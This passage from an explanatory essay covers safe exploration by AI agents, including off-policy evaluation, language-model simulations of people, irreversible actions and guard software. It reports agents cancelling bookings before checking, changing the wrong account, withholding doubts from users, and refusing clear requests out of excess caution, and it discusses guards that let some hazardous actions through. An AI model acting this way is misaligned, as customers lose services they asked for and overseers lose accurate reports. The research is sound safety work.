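| Shift workers | A | 240 | 120 | 0 / 0.8 = 0 | 0 |
| Shift workers | B | 60 | 42 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 210 |
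| Others | A | 560 | 364 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 455 |
| Others | B | 140 | 84 | 0 / 0.2 = 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 610 | | 665 |

The old policy helped 61% of customers, and the new one would help an estimated 66.5%. Nobody has ever used the new policy, and the company made this estimate without giving anyone a routine just to test it.

The estimate is less precise than a live trial of the same size. Only 60 shift workers got B, and each of them counts five times, so if one more of them had had a good night, the estimate would rise by half a percentage point. The company would need about 5,300 old records to match the precision of trying the new policy on 1,000 customers. But it may well have that many, and customers would lose at most some privacy if it read them.

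Reweighting also can't reveal harms that nobody recorded, such as car accidents.

### Options that nobody tried

If the agent had never given B to a shift worker, the 210 weighted successes would disappear and the estimate would fall to 45.5%. This is equivalent to assuming that every shift worker would sleep badly with B.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the estimate is always too low, on average, by the reward that the new policy would get from options the old one never tried. Here that is 30% of customers times a 70% success rate, or 21 percentage points. More records of customers who didn't get B wouldn't reduce the error, because they don't show how well B works.

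Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies. The company can forbid untried options, guess their results from similar cases, or consider only new policies that rarely choose them. They found the last especially effective. But whichever remedy the company uses, somebody has to try B with shift workers to learn how well it works for them.

*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) identifies two especially hard cases: completely new options, and old policies that made their choices without any randomness. Agents built on language models may often involve both. An agent that always gives the advice it thinks best produces no data on the alternatives, and one that writes its own advice rarely uses the same words twice, so almost every reply is a new option. The company could sort replies into a few kinds and evaluate those, but it would have to assume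 that all replies of one kind work about equally well.

Off-policy evaluation therefore gets more out of past exploration without removing the need for it. The Oralytics researchers provided for this exploration by always keeping the chance of a message above 0% and below 100%. Exploration can also be limited to options that already look good. Douglas and colleagues simulated evaluating a policy that chooses among the best ten of a service's 10,000 possible recommendations. With 1,000 records of random choices among the ten that already looked best, they could evaluate the policy as accurately as with 100,000 records of random choices among all 10,000. But they also show that if a company doesn't know which options are good or which policies it will want to evaluate, the safest plan is to give every option an equal chance, which exposes the most people to bad options.

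A company can also check beforehand how far to trust an estimate. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that the risk of error depends on how far the new policy departs from the old one, which the company can measure from its existing records. Such warning signs correlated only moderately with the actual errors, at about 0.4.

### Simulated participants

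There are no records for a new routine, but the company could ask a language model how customers would react. In the simplest version, someone writes a prompt describing a person, such as a 43-year-old nurse from Ohio, and tells the model to answer as she would.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gave the model far more information. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave a model each person's interview and survey answers, withheld the answers it had to predict, and told it to imitate that person. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

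People don't always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues asked everyone again two weeks later. These are the shares of answers to a long-running national survey that each method got right:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
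| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulations were 92% as accurate as the people themselves. (Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) gave a figure of 85% for an earlier version.) Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on the same scale, so the simulations covered about two thirds of the distance between that crude method and people's own consistency. This is impressive, but less so than the 92% figure suggests. The simple kind of simulation, also the cheapest, was hardly better than the crude method.

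In the economic games, the simulations were no more accurate than predicting that everyone would make the average choice. Their choices were closer than real people's to the one that earned the most money.

### Predicting what a change will do

To replace an experiment, an agent has to predict the difference between two options, which is harder than predicting answers. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the best simulations distinguished large effects from small ones well, with a correlation of 0.92, but typically made the effects 4.9 times too large. The correlation deserves little weight because it is based on only five experiments.

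Exaggerated effects matter even if a company uses simulations only to plan a trial. The number of people a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so a planner who expects an effect 4.9 times too large will recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required. Those people will then take a risk for a trial that is probably too small to detect the real effect.

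A much larger test had similar results. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) compared GPT-4's predictions with the results of 70 American survey experiments on 119,330 people. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. This was also true for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. But GPT-4 again overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley. He thinks such predictions could help with pilot studies but can't replace people.

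Predictions seem to get worse as experiments move closer to ordinary life. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that GPT-4's predictions correlated poorly with field experiments. In 2010, Facebook tested voting reminders on 61 million people, and showing which friends had already voted raised turnout by about 0.4%. Researchers later tried to repeat this with 20,000 simulated users and found an effect of 3.9% (Kwok, *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over*, 2025). One of them suggested that simulated users give the message their full attention, while real users see a post about football and forget the message.

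Simulations can beat simple statistics at describing what different groups think. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) found that its model got the direction of group differences right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. But simulations can do worse than simple statistics at estimating the effects of an intervention. Li and Ji's *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) used an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries that tested 11 ways of encouraging concern and action about climate change. Three language models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regressions, but their errors in estimating the effects were twice as large, at around 9 percentage points.

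When Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, the estimates of effects got worse in eight cases out of nine. The errors were larger for what people did than for what they believed. Among real people, beliefs about the climate had a correlation of only 0.11 with action, but among one model's simulated people it was 0.39. Li and Ji used small models that are now old, so newer ones may do better, but a company can't tell whether its estimates of effects are accurate by checking only that simulated customers sound like real ones.

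### Twelve classic experiments

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 well-known studies of judgment, economic games and social behavior and ran them on ten language models. It described the participants to the models in four ways, from no description to a full life story, and analyzed the answers with the original studies' statistical methods.

They calculated two scores. One measures whether people and simulations support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. If the human data make an effect's existence h likely, and the simulated data make it s likely, the basic formula is

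agreement = h·s + (1 − h)·(1 − s)

For example, when h is 99% and s is 20%, the agreement is about 0.21. The best combination of model and description scored 0.53 overall, while a perfect imitation would have scored nearly 1.

The other score, for the size of effects, is

consistency = ρ · C

where ρ is the correlation between the human effects and the simulated ones, and C falls below 1 when the simulated effects are on the wrong scale. If every simulated effect were exactly twice the human one, ρ would be 1 but C would be at most 0.8. The best combination scored 0.265. Even an ideal repetition of the studies with real people would score only about 0.93, because the original measurements contain random error.

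The low scores came mainly from ρ, which never exceeded 0.31. The simulations didn't reliably show which effects were large in people, and a company would need that information to choose which of several options to test. The models usually recognized the studies, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the failure. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model produces an expected participant instead of the variety found among real people.

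This conflicts with Ashokkumar and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 ranked effects well, perhaps because the experiments differed. Ashokkumar and colleagues' experiments asked people to read something and answer questions, which suits a language model. Liu and colleagues included economic games, where the simulations did worst. They also tested mostly small or cheap models, but the larger ones did no better.

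None of these studies used a simulation to predict a physical outcome. A language model may predict what a customer will say about a new bedtime routine, but it has no body, so it cannot try the routine to see how it affects sleep.

### How many people can a simulation replace?

A simulation that can't replace a trial might still make the trial smaller. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested this with digital twins, which are simulations of particular people. Each twin was based on hundreds of answers from one of 2,058 Americans. Statisticians can combine twins with a smaller number of real participants:

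estimate = average twin prediction + average of (real result − twin prediction)

The second average covers only the real participants and corrects for errors in the twins' predictions. Suppose the twins predict that 80% of all customers will sleep well with routine B. One hundred real customers try it, and 60 sleep well, although their twins also predicted 80%. The twins were 20 percentage points too high, so the estimate for all customers is 80% − 20% = 60%. That may well be right, but the company could have got the same number from the 100 real customers alone.

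Twins add precision only if they can predict which customers will do better than others given the same routine. If twins' and people's results correlate at ρ among customers given the same routine, twins can replace at most ρ² of the participants. Halving a trial would require a correlation of about 0.71. Across 12 behavioral experiments, Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.028 and a maximum of 0.26. Even at the maximum, twins could replace at most 6.7% of participants, which isn't enough to make up for recruiting 10% too few people.

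In one experiment the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 for people, but the correlation was 0.003, so using them would not have reduced the number of participants needed. These twins used an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, but in a second test, newer models still reduced that number by at most 6.9%. If customers' earlier sleep correlates at 0.7 with their later sleep, using the company's own records would spare about seven times as many people from taking part as using the best twins.

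### Can a simulated person suffer?

Russell and Burch counted something as a replacement only if it couldn't suffer. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that simulated people might not meet this condition. A very capable AI system studying human psychology might simulate vast numbers of minds in enough detail to make them conscious, expose them to all kinds of experiences, and delete them once it had learned what it needed. Bostrom called this mind crime. The worry depends on the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, which philosophers dispute. If that view is correct, a detailed enough simulation would only replace the experiment's subjects with others who could also suffer, and there could be far more of them.

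The simulated participants in today's studies give little reason to think this is happening. Park and colleagues' simulation of a person is a language model that reads her interview and picks an answer. It doesn't reproduce the workings of her brain, and it can predict that she had a bad night without anything experiencing one. Its accuracy isn't much evidence of an inner life either, because a simple program that hardly anyone thinks has feelings can match it. Park and colleagues trained a set of decision trees, which sorts people by their other answers, and it got 72.6% of the survey right, almost exactly the same as the best simulations.

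This doesn't settle whether the language model itself has experiences, but that question arises whatever the model is doing, and playing a survey participant probably doesn't make it much more pressing. A simulation that kept its memories and suffered through months of imitated insomnia would be a harder case. It would be sensible to apply reduction and refinement there too, and simulate no more of a person than the question requires.

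Harm to real people is a more immediate concern. Stanford HAI warns that these simulations hold sensitive data and can mimic the people they copy, and calls for monitoring and consent. Park and colleagues' participants agreed to their interviews and received $60, but a company could simulate its customers from their chats and sleep records without asking them. Simulations also make it easier to find out what manipulates people. Bickley notes that GPT-4 could help identify which social media posts would most discourage people from getting COVID vaccines.

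### When a substitute is good enough

A substitute is good enough if the experiment would be unlikely to change the decision. In the off-policy example, the new policy seemed to help 5.5 more customers in every hundred. With 1,000 records, the margin of error on that gain is about 6 points, so there may be no gain, and a live trial could be worthwhile. With 10,000 records, the margin is less than 2 points. The company should then switch its shift workers to B without a trial, because a trial would keep some of them on a routine that helps 20 fewer in every hundred. This assumes that customers haven't changed much since the agent made the records and that any serious harm would appear in the records.

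Before a company relies on a simulation, it should check that the simulation can predict the results of real experiments on the same kind of outcome. If it passes, its tendency to exaggerate can even be useful. Suppose simulations have regularly overestimated the effects of new greetings, and the company would adopt a greeting only if it brought 2% more replies. If the simulation predicts a gain of 1%, the company can skip the real experiment, because the true gain is probably smaller. But if the simulation predicts that a new bedtime routine will help 10 more customers in every hundred, the real number could be five or none, and the simulation doesn't show how the routine affects customers' driving the next day.

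The company also shouldn't rely on that prediction to give everyone the routine without a trial. Doing so would expose more people than an experiment would, as the executive does when she sends all her staff an untested letter about savings. For now, a simulation can justify dropping an option or choosing which ones to test first, but it can't justify skipping the test of a risky option the company plans to use.

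A simulation can also wrongly reject an option. Customers lose almost nothing if that option is a greeting, but they can lose a lot if it is a good routine. A small, careful live trial is still justified when a simulation is the only evidence against a promising routine.

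## How can an agent explore where mistakes cannot be undone?

A small trial limits how many people a mistake affects, but not how long the effects last. If the sleep-watch company's support agent also manages accounts, it might try an unfamiliar "reset profile" command on one customer and erase three years of her sleep records. The agent could then avoid repeating the mistake with other customers, but it could not restore her records.

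Most guarantees in learning theory don't cover mistakes that cannot be undone. They show that a learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as it makes more choices. That is reassuring only if every loss is limited and later successes can make up for it. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe several ways researchers have assumed this. Some suppose that the learner can get from any state to any other. Some restart it at regular intervals. Others judge it only by how well it does from its current state, so a self-driving car that has hit a wall can still get a perfect score, because no other driver could do better with a wrecked car.

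Without an assumption of this kind, the problem has no general solution. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions, where one leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. If nothing indicates which is which, no rule can guarantee a good result. A cautious agent therefore needs information from a source other than its own trial and error.

### An agent that must try everything

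*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that meeting even a modest guarantee can be fatal to an agent. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1 in every environment whose behavior a computer could calculate, the gap between its expected future reward and the best it could achieve from its current position shrinks to zero. An agent stuck in a trap can still meet this standard, because it is compared only with the best it could do from inside the trap.

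The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever. Suppose that an agent overrides its overheating alarm 50 times and then stops for good. Everything it has seen is consistent with an environment in which the 51st override brings maximum reward from then on. The agent must do well in that environment too, which requires making the 51st attempt. The same reasoning applies to every later override, so the agent has to keep trying forever.

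If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1%, the agent's chance of avoiding disaster is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. It can escape these odds only if the dangerous action becomes unavailable. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an agent that can no longer harm itself has usually lost many ordinary abilities too. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who isn't allowed a pen.

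The theorem doesn't apply to an algorithm that chooses among five approved bedtime routines, because none of its options is destructive. It also concerns an unlimited future, and no company promises that its agent will do well in every computable world. But it shows that "keep exploring until you are sure" is a bad instruction for an agent with general tools. An agent that stops exploring before it is sure may still miss something valuable. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, which he never tested.

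An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. In another of their examples, one action always earns half a point. The other earns nothing until some unknown step and one point from then on, but there is an even chance that it never earns anything. Each step counts 90% as much as the one before. At the start, trying the uncertain action once and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, there is only about a 1% chance that it will ever earn anything, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the safe action. An agent that weighs the odds therefore stops trying, and in the unlikely case that the uncertain action starts earning points at step 101, the agent never finds out.

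### A floor under performance

One way to limit exploration is to require that it never cost more than a fixed share of what the agent would have achieved by sticking to its usual choice. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new web pages but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. Write μ₀ for the average payoff of the usual page, α for the allowance (here 0.1), and μ(s) for the average payoff of whatever the company shows visitor s. After every visitor t, it must be true that

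μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α)·t·μ₀

The difference between the two sides is a budget for exploring. Each use of the usual page earns μ₀ and raises the requirement by only 0.9·μ₀, so it adds 0.1·μ₀ to the budget. If the company knows nothing about a new page, it has to allow for the possibility that the page earns nothing. Showing it once could then use up 0.9·μ₀. The company therefore needs

0.9·μ₀ / 0.1·μ₀ = 9

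uses of the old page for each use of the new one, and it must show the old page to the first nine visitors before it tries anything.

The rule becomes less strict as evidence arrives. Suppose routine A helps 60% of customers, so the floor is 54%, and the agent is confident that routine B helps at least 30%. Each use of A adds 6 points to the budget and each use of B subtracts at most 24, so the agent can try B after every four uses of A. Wu and colleagues built an algorithm that works this way, judging options by the lowest payoff consistent with its data. They proved that the extra regret from the safety rule is proportional to 1/α, so halving the allowance α doubles it. In the worst case, no other algorithm can do much better.

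The performance floor protects the company's total but not any particular customer, so it needs a separate ban on severe harm. Wu and colleagues assume that the worst possible average payoff is zero. If trying B could injure someone permanently, and the company counts the injury as equal to failing to help 10,000 customers, the budget would allow one injury after about 167,000 uses of A. An agent with 10,000 customers a day would reach that number in 17 days.

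It also needs a safe baseline, which is hard to establish. If 450 customers have followed routine A without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 1 in 150. Wu and colleagues' algorithm can learn the baseline's average payoff as it goes, but an average doesn't rule out rare disasters.

Lasting effects make the floor unreliable. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that when actions change what happens later, a learner cannot guarantee that its total reward will never fall below what the baseline would have earned. Returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget either. If distrust cut routine A's success rate to 48%, as in the earlier example, each further use of A would add to the agent's shortfall against a floor of 54%.

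### Asking for help

An agent can also learn about a dangerous action from someone who already knows about it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that faces a series of situations and, in each one, either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do. The payoff for each decision is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. A high average isn't enough, because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 decisions has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

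They first prove that asking the mentor doesn't work in general. If the agent asks about a shrinking share of situations, in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even when the mentor never would. This is because there can be very many kinds of situation, and advice about one may reveal nothing about the next.

Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The agent must know a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and that set must be simple enough to learn from examples. Advice must also carry over between similar situations. If x and x′ are two situations, and the agent uses the mentor's advice for x′ in situation x, the added risk of catastrophe can be at most

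L·‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them and L is a constant. If a doctor thinks a routine is safe for a healthy woman of 40, for example, it should be nearly as safe for a healthy woman of 41.

The algorithm keeps a weighted list of policies the mentor might be following. It occasionally asks for help at random to find out which are right, which keeps its mistakes rare. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering, so that any mistake it does make is small. As the number of decisions grows, its added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's and the share of decisions on which it asks for help both shrink towards zero.

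That share may shrink very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the guaranteed limit on it falls roughly in proportion to

T^(−1/(4n + 2))

With one number, the agent needs 64 times as many decisions to halve the limit. With two it needs about 1,000 times as many, and with ten about 4 trillion times as many. This is a worst-case limit, so a real agent might become independent much sooner. But a support agent that knows each customer's age, weight, working hours, medication and bedtime already has at least five numbers. The theorem is therefore not a good reason to expect that such an agent will stop needing its mentor.

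The first result covers only avoiding catastrophe, which an agent might manage by doing nothing useful. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend it to agents that must also earn high rewards in a world where actions have permanent effects. They think theirs may be the first proof that an agent can do this while becoming self-sufficient in an unlimited, unfamiliar environment.

The mentor's reliability limits the agent's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe. Cohen and colleagues' results with an agent called Mentee are a little more encouraging. Mentee explores only by letting a mentor act for it, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple simulated environment with traps, it did better than both its weak mentor and several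 agents that explored for themselves.

Letting the mentor act has an advantage over asking him to approve the agent's ideas. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never take some complicated and dangerous series of steps, simply because it is unfamiliar, yet fail to recognize the danger if an agent proposes it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a similar idea with several trusted mentors. The agent normally pursues reward, but it lets a mentor take over at random times, less often as time goes on, and whenever it estimates that its prospects are below a set level. This is meant to keep the agent from doing anything that all of its mentors would avoid.

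A mentor, like a fixed range of approved actions, keeps the agent from discovering anything new. Without a mentor, an agent can only hold back. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that may abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. The agent's regret can still grow more slowly than the number of decisions if the situations all come from one unchanging source, but the customers of a growing company probably don't come from such a source.

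### Waiting for information

Sometimes an agent can simply wait, because it will soon learn what it needs to know without a mentor or an experiment. Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered this for building on wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Someone who waits can still build next year, whereas building now destroys wilderness that can't be restored if it turns out to have been valuable.

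Suppose the company's agent is deciding whether to delete a folder of old sleep recordings. Deleting it today instead of next month saves $10. After that, if nobody needs the recordings, being rid of them saves another $300. But there is a 10% chance that a doctor will ask for them during the month, in which case having deleted them costs $2,000. The average later benefit of deletion is

0.9 × $300 − 0.1 × $2,000 = $70

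An agent that relies on this average compares $80 for deleting now with $70 for deleting next month, and deletes now. But if it waits, it will know by next month whether a doctor has asked, and can choose to delete the folder only if nobody has. This plan is worth 0.9 × $300 = $270.

The difference between $270 and $70 is called the option value, or quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it in general as

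E[max{B(keep), B(delete)}] − max{E[B(keep)], E[B(delete)]}

where B is the later benefit and E means the average over what might happen. This is the same comparison as in Good's theorem, and it can't be negative for the same reason. Fisher admits that he and generations of other analysts had sometimes used the simple average instead.

An irreversible act can still be worth taking despite the option value it gives up. If deleting the folder today saved more than $200, waiting would be a mistake. Option value also depends on learning something while waiting. The OECD's guidance on weighing costs and benefits makes the chance to learn more a condition of quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish information that arrives whatever the decision from information that only the act can provide. A company that wants to know whether there is oil under the seabed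 has to drill, which strengthens the case for drilling at least one well.

This distinction separates most of an agent's account management from most of its experiments. The agent can ask or wait to find out whether anyone needs a folder. But it can't learn whether routine B helps people sleep unless somebody tries B, so waiting achieves nothing, and a small trial may be the equivalent of the first well.

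### Do language-model agents know when to stop?

This theory helps only if an agent notices that it is about to do something permanent. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of office and customer-service tasks in simulated software. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and hold back from the other, which differs in a single detail. For example, an instruction may omit something essential, a tool may fail, or two records may disagree. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. A model that ignores the details and decides at random whether to act can expect at most 25%.

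The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. Some agents acted before checking for problems. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight, found that no suitable seat existed, and reported the problem to a customer who was left without a flight. The ability to complete tasks was only weakly related to the ability to hold back, so Liu and colleagues don't expect better task-solving alone to fix this.

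The scores are weaker evidence about permanent damage than they seem, because in 132 of the 263 pairs the agent only had to produce a report or analysis, and the worst outcome was a wrong answer. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, are also no longer the newest.

One likely cause is that developers reward agents for finishing. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that in one popular test, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checks it. The paper also cites a finding that the usual graders for web-browsing agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

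### Skipping a cheap check

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, examined a narrower mistake. A user asks an agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", but two reservations match. The agent can search, open records and cancel, and it can't undo a cancellation. They ran 16 tasks of this kind on 36 earlier models and on three of the newest: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. They varied only what the search returned. These are the shares of runs in which the agents went ahead:

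| What the search returned | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two matches | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

When the search returned a count of two, the earlier models could have looked at the other reservation with one more search, but most did so in fewer than half of their runs. They rarely cancelled after looking, but cancelled in about three quarters of the runs where they didn't look. Most of the models could report the count correctly when asked, so ignorance wasn't the main problem. The newest models always looked and never cancelled. More reasoning may partly explain this. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of one earlier model, gpt-oss-120b,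 the share of runs in which it looked rose from under 10% to over 90%.

The user's wording also affected whether models went ahead. In another set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete something, such as a folder, and the record showed that it held one item. Earlier models that usually acted on valid requests went ahead 67% of the time, but only 28% when the user falsely added that the folder was empty, probably because the claim gave the models something to check. In the reservation tasks, however, adding "there is only one" raised the rate from 65% to 78%.

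The results are encouraging about the newest models, at least for this mistake, but less so about the software around them. When the search hid the second reservation completely, the newest models cancelled almost every time, and however careful they were, they could not have known to do otherwise. Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a standard test of retail agents. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the search also asked for the customer's street, the agents succeeded about as often as they did with only one such customer.

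### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

A company can have separate software check each action instead of relying on the agent's judgment. The company first has to decide which actions are irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that the idea is poorly defined, because time runs in only one direction and so every loss is irreversible in a sense. In that sense, even the ten seconds a customer spends on a question are an irreversible loss.

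Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of actions, from R0, for actions that only read information, to R4, for actions such as sending a message to outsiders. An action counts as exactly reversible only if someone recorded the earlier state, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Software asks for approval before any action that isn't exactly reversible, and it treats unfamiliar actions as R4.

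They applied the rules to recordings of 2,158 agent runs, some of which included attempts to trick the agent. The software would have stopped all 29 harmful actions they could identify, while a simple rule that asks for approval before any change would have stopped 18. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simple rule. All of the improvement came from treating a web page visit as a possible leak after the agent had read private data, so the result supports that rule more than it supports the five classes.

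The labels were unreliable. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and only 75 matched the original list. Most of the others put the action in a more serious class. The two researchers also found that undoing an action can cause its own damage. Restoring a file to an earlier version may erase what a colleague has written since, and deleting a table that the agent created can destroy a row that somebody else has added.

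Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, went further and blocked actions automatically. People wrote down how each tool's effects could be reversed, and the software refused any change for which it couldn't find a good enough series of steps back. They tried it with six models in simulated customer service, and measured the average task reward, from 0 to 1, without the software and with it:

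| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

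Results improved in eight of the 18 cases, mainly for weak models handling airline bookings. The two strongest models did worse with airline customers and lost about half of their reward with retail customers. Blocking a weak model's changes may do little harm because they are often wrong, whereas a better model's changes are more often what the customer asked for. But task reward doesn't measure how much damage the software prevented, so some of the loss may have been justified.

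Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's software pauses an action rather than refusing it when required information is missing, the agent can't confirm something it is relying on, or nobody has authorized the step. It then asks a specific question, runs one check or hands the task to a person. In 144 scenarios, it blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions, while usability on authorized tasks was between 75% and 92%. Roughly one hazardous action in ten still got through, so a company shouldn't rely on it alone where a single mistake would be a disaster.

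### The cost of too much caution

An agent that can take irreversible actions can still be too cautious. When it refuses a customer's legitimate request, the customer bears a loss, which is sometimes permanent. The case for waiting depends on both options staying open. If the last seat on a flight to a funeral is on sale only until midnight, delaying until morning for approval is itself an irreversible choice.

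Zhao and colleagues added a line to the earlier models' instructions that limited them to what the user's words authorized. When the search gave a count of two reservations, the cancellation rate fell from 54% to 9%. But most models became at least 20 percentage points less likely to act when there was only one reservation and nothing was wrong. For a rough estimate of the trade-off, suppose that 20 of every 1,000 requests match two reservations, and that an agent that cancels one of them chooses correctly half the time. The extra line would prevent four or five wrong cancellations, but about 200 customers with clear requests wouldn't get what they asked for. The line is worthwhile only if a wrong cancellation is more than about 40 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal or delay.

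A simple check avoids most of this trade-off. The newest models acted on nearly all of the clear requests and on none of those where the search revealed a second match, because they opened the other record before deciding. An agent should therefore look first if looking changes nothing, ask the customer if looking can't resolve the uncertainty, and refuse only if it can do neither.

A company can also make fewer of its actions permanent. If it keeps deleted recordings for 30 days, the agent's mistakes can be repaired during that time. But somebody has to notice them, and the agent may not mention its doubts. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier models a tool for undoing their actions, models that had held back acted more often. Twelve models went ahead when the search showed a count of two, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The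 company should therefore send the customer its own notice of every deletion, so that she can object while the recordings still exist.

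## What limits apply when an agent probes computer systems it does not own?

The sleep-watch company can keep deleted recordings for 30 days because they are on its own servers, but it can't arrange that on anyone else's. Suppose a customer asks the support agent to send her sleep records to her clinic, and the agent doesn't know which of the clinic's web addresses accepts them. The agent could ask the clinic or try addresses until one works. Trying is faster, but the clinic hasn't agreed to it, and its staff would see only a stranger testing their system.

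### What a query costs its target

Every request uses some of a server's time and bandwidth. A single request uses very little, but the total can be large. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that downloads of images, videos and other media were using 50% more bandwidth than in January 2024. Most of the growth came from crawlers, programs that read websites automatically, which were collecting images for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, so the average bot page view caused about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as the average human one. This is because people mostly read popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those in data centers around the world. Crawlers also read obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centers.

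Smaller sites have less capacity to spare. In March 2025, GNOME, a project that makes desktop software for Linux, began requiring browsers to solve a small puzzle before visitors could see its code. About 81,000 requests arrived in two and a half hours, and only 3% passed. That same month, Drew DeVault, who runs the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote that he was spending between 20% and 100% of his working time each week fighting off crawlers.

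An agent that checks one page for one customer has a negligible effect, like a single request from a crawler, so the developer has to count what all the copies of the agent do together.

A probe can also alarm the system's owner. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that attackers systematically probed its public systems in May 2026 and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR still regarded this and an earlier theft of an access key as near-misses, and increased its spending on security. A clinic that notices somebody guessing its addresses can't easily tell a helpful agent from an attacker, so it may pay for an investigation either way.

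Finally, the agent may see private information. If one of the addresses returns a list of other patients' appointments, the agent has already breached their privacy, even if it deletes its copy. The clinic may then have to tell every patient on the list about the breach.

### Scanning with good manners

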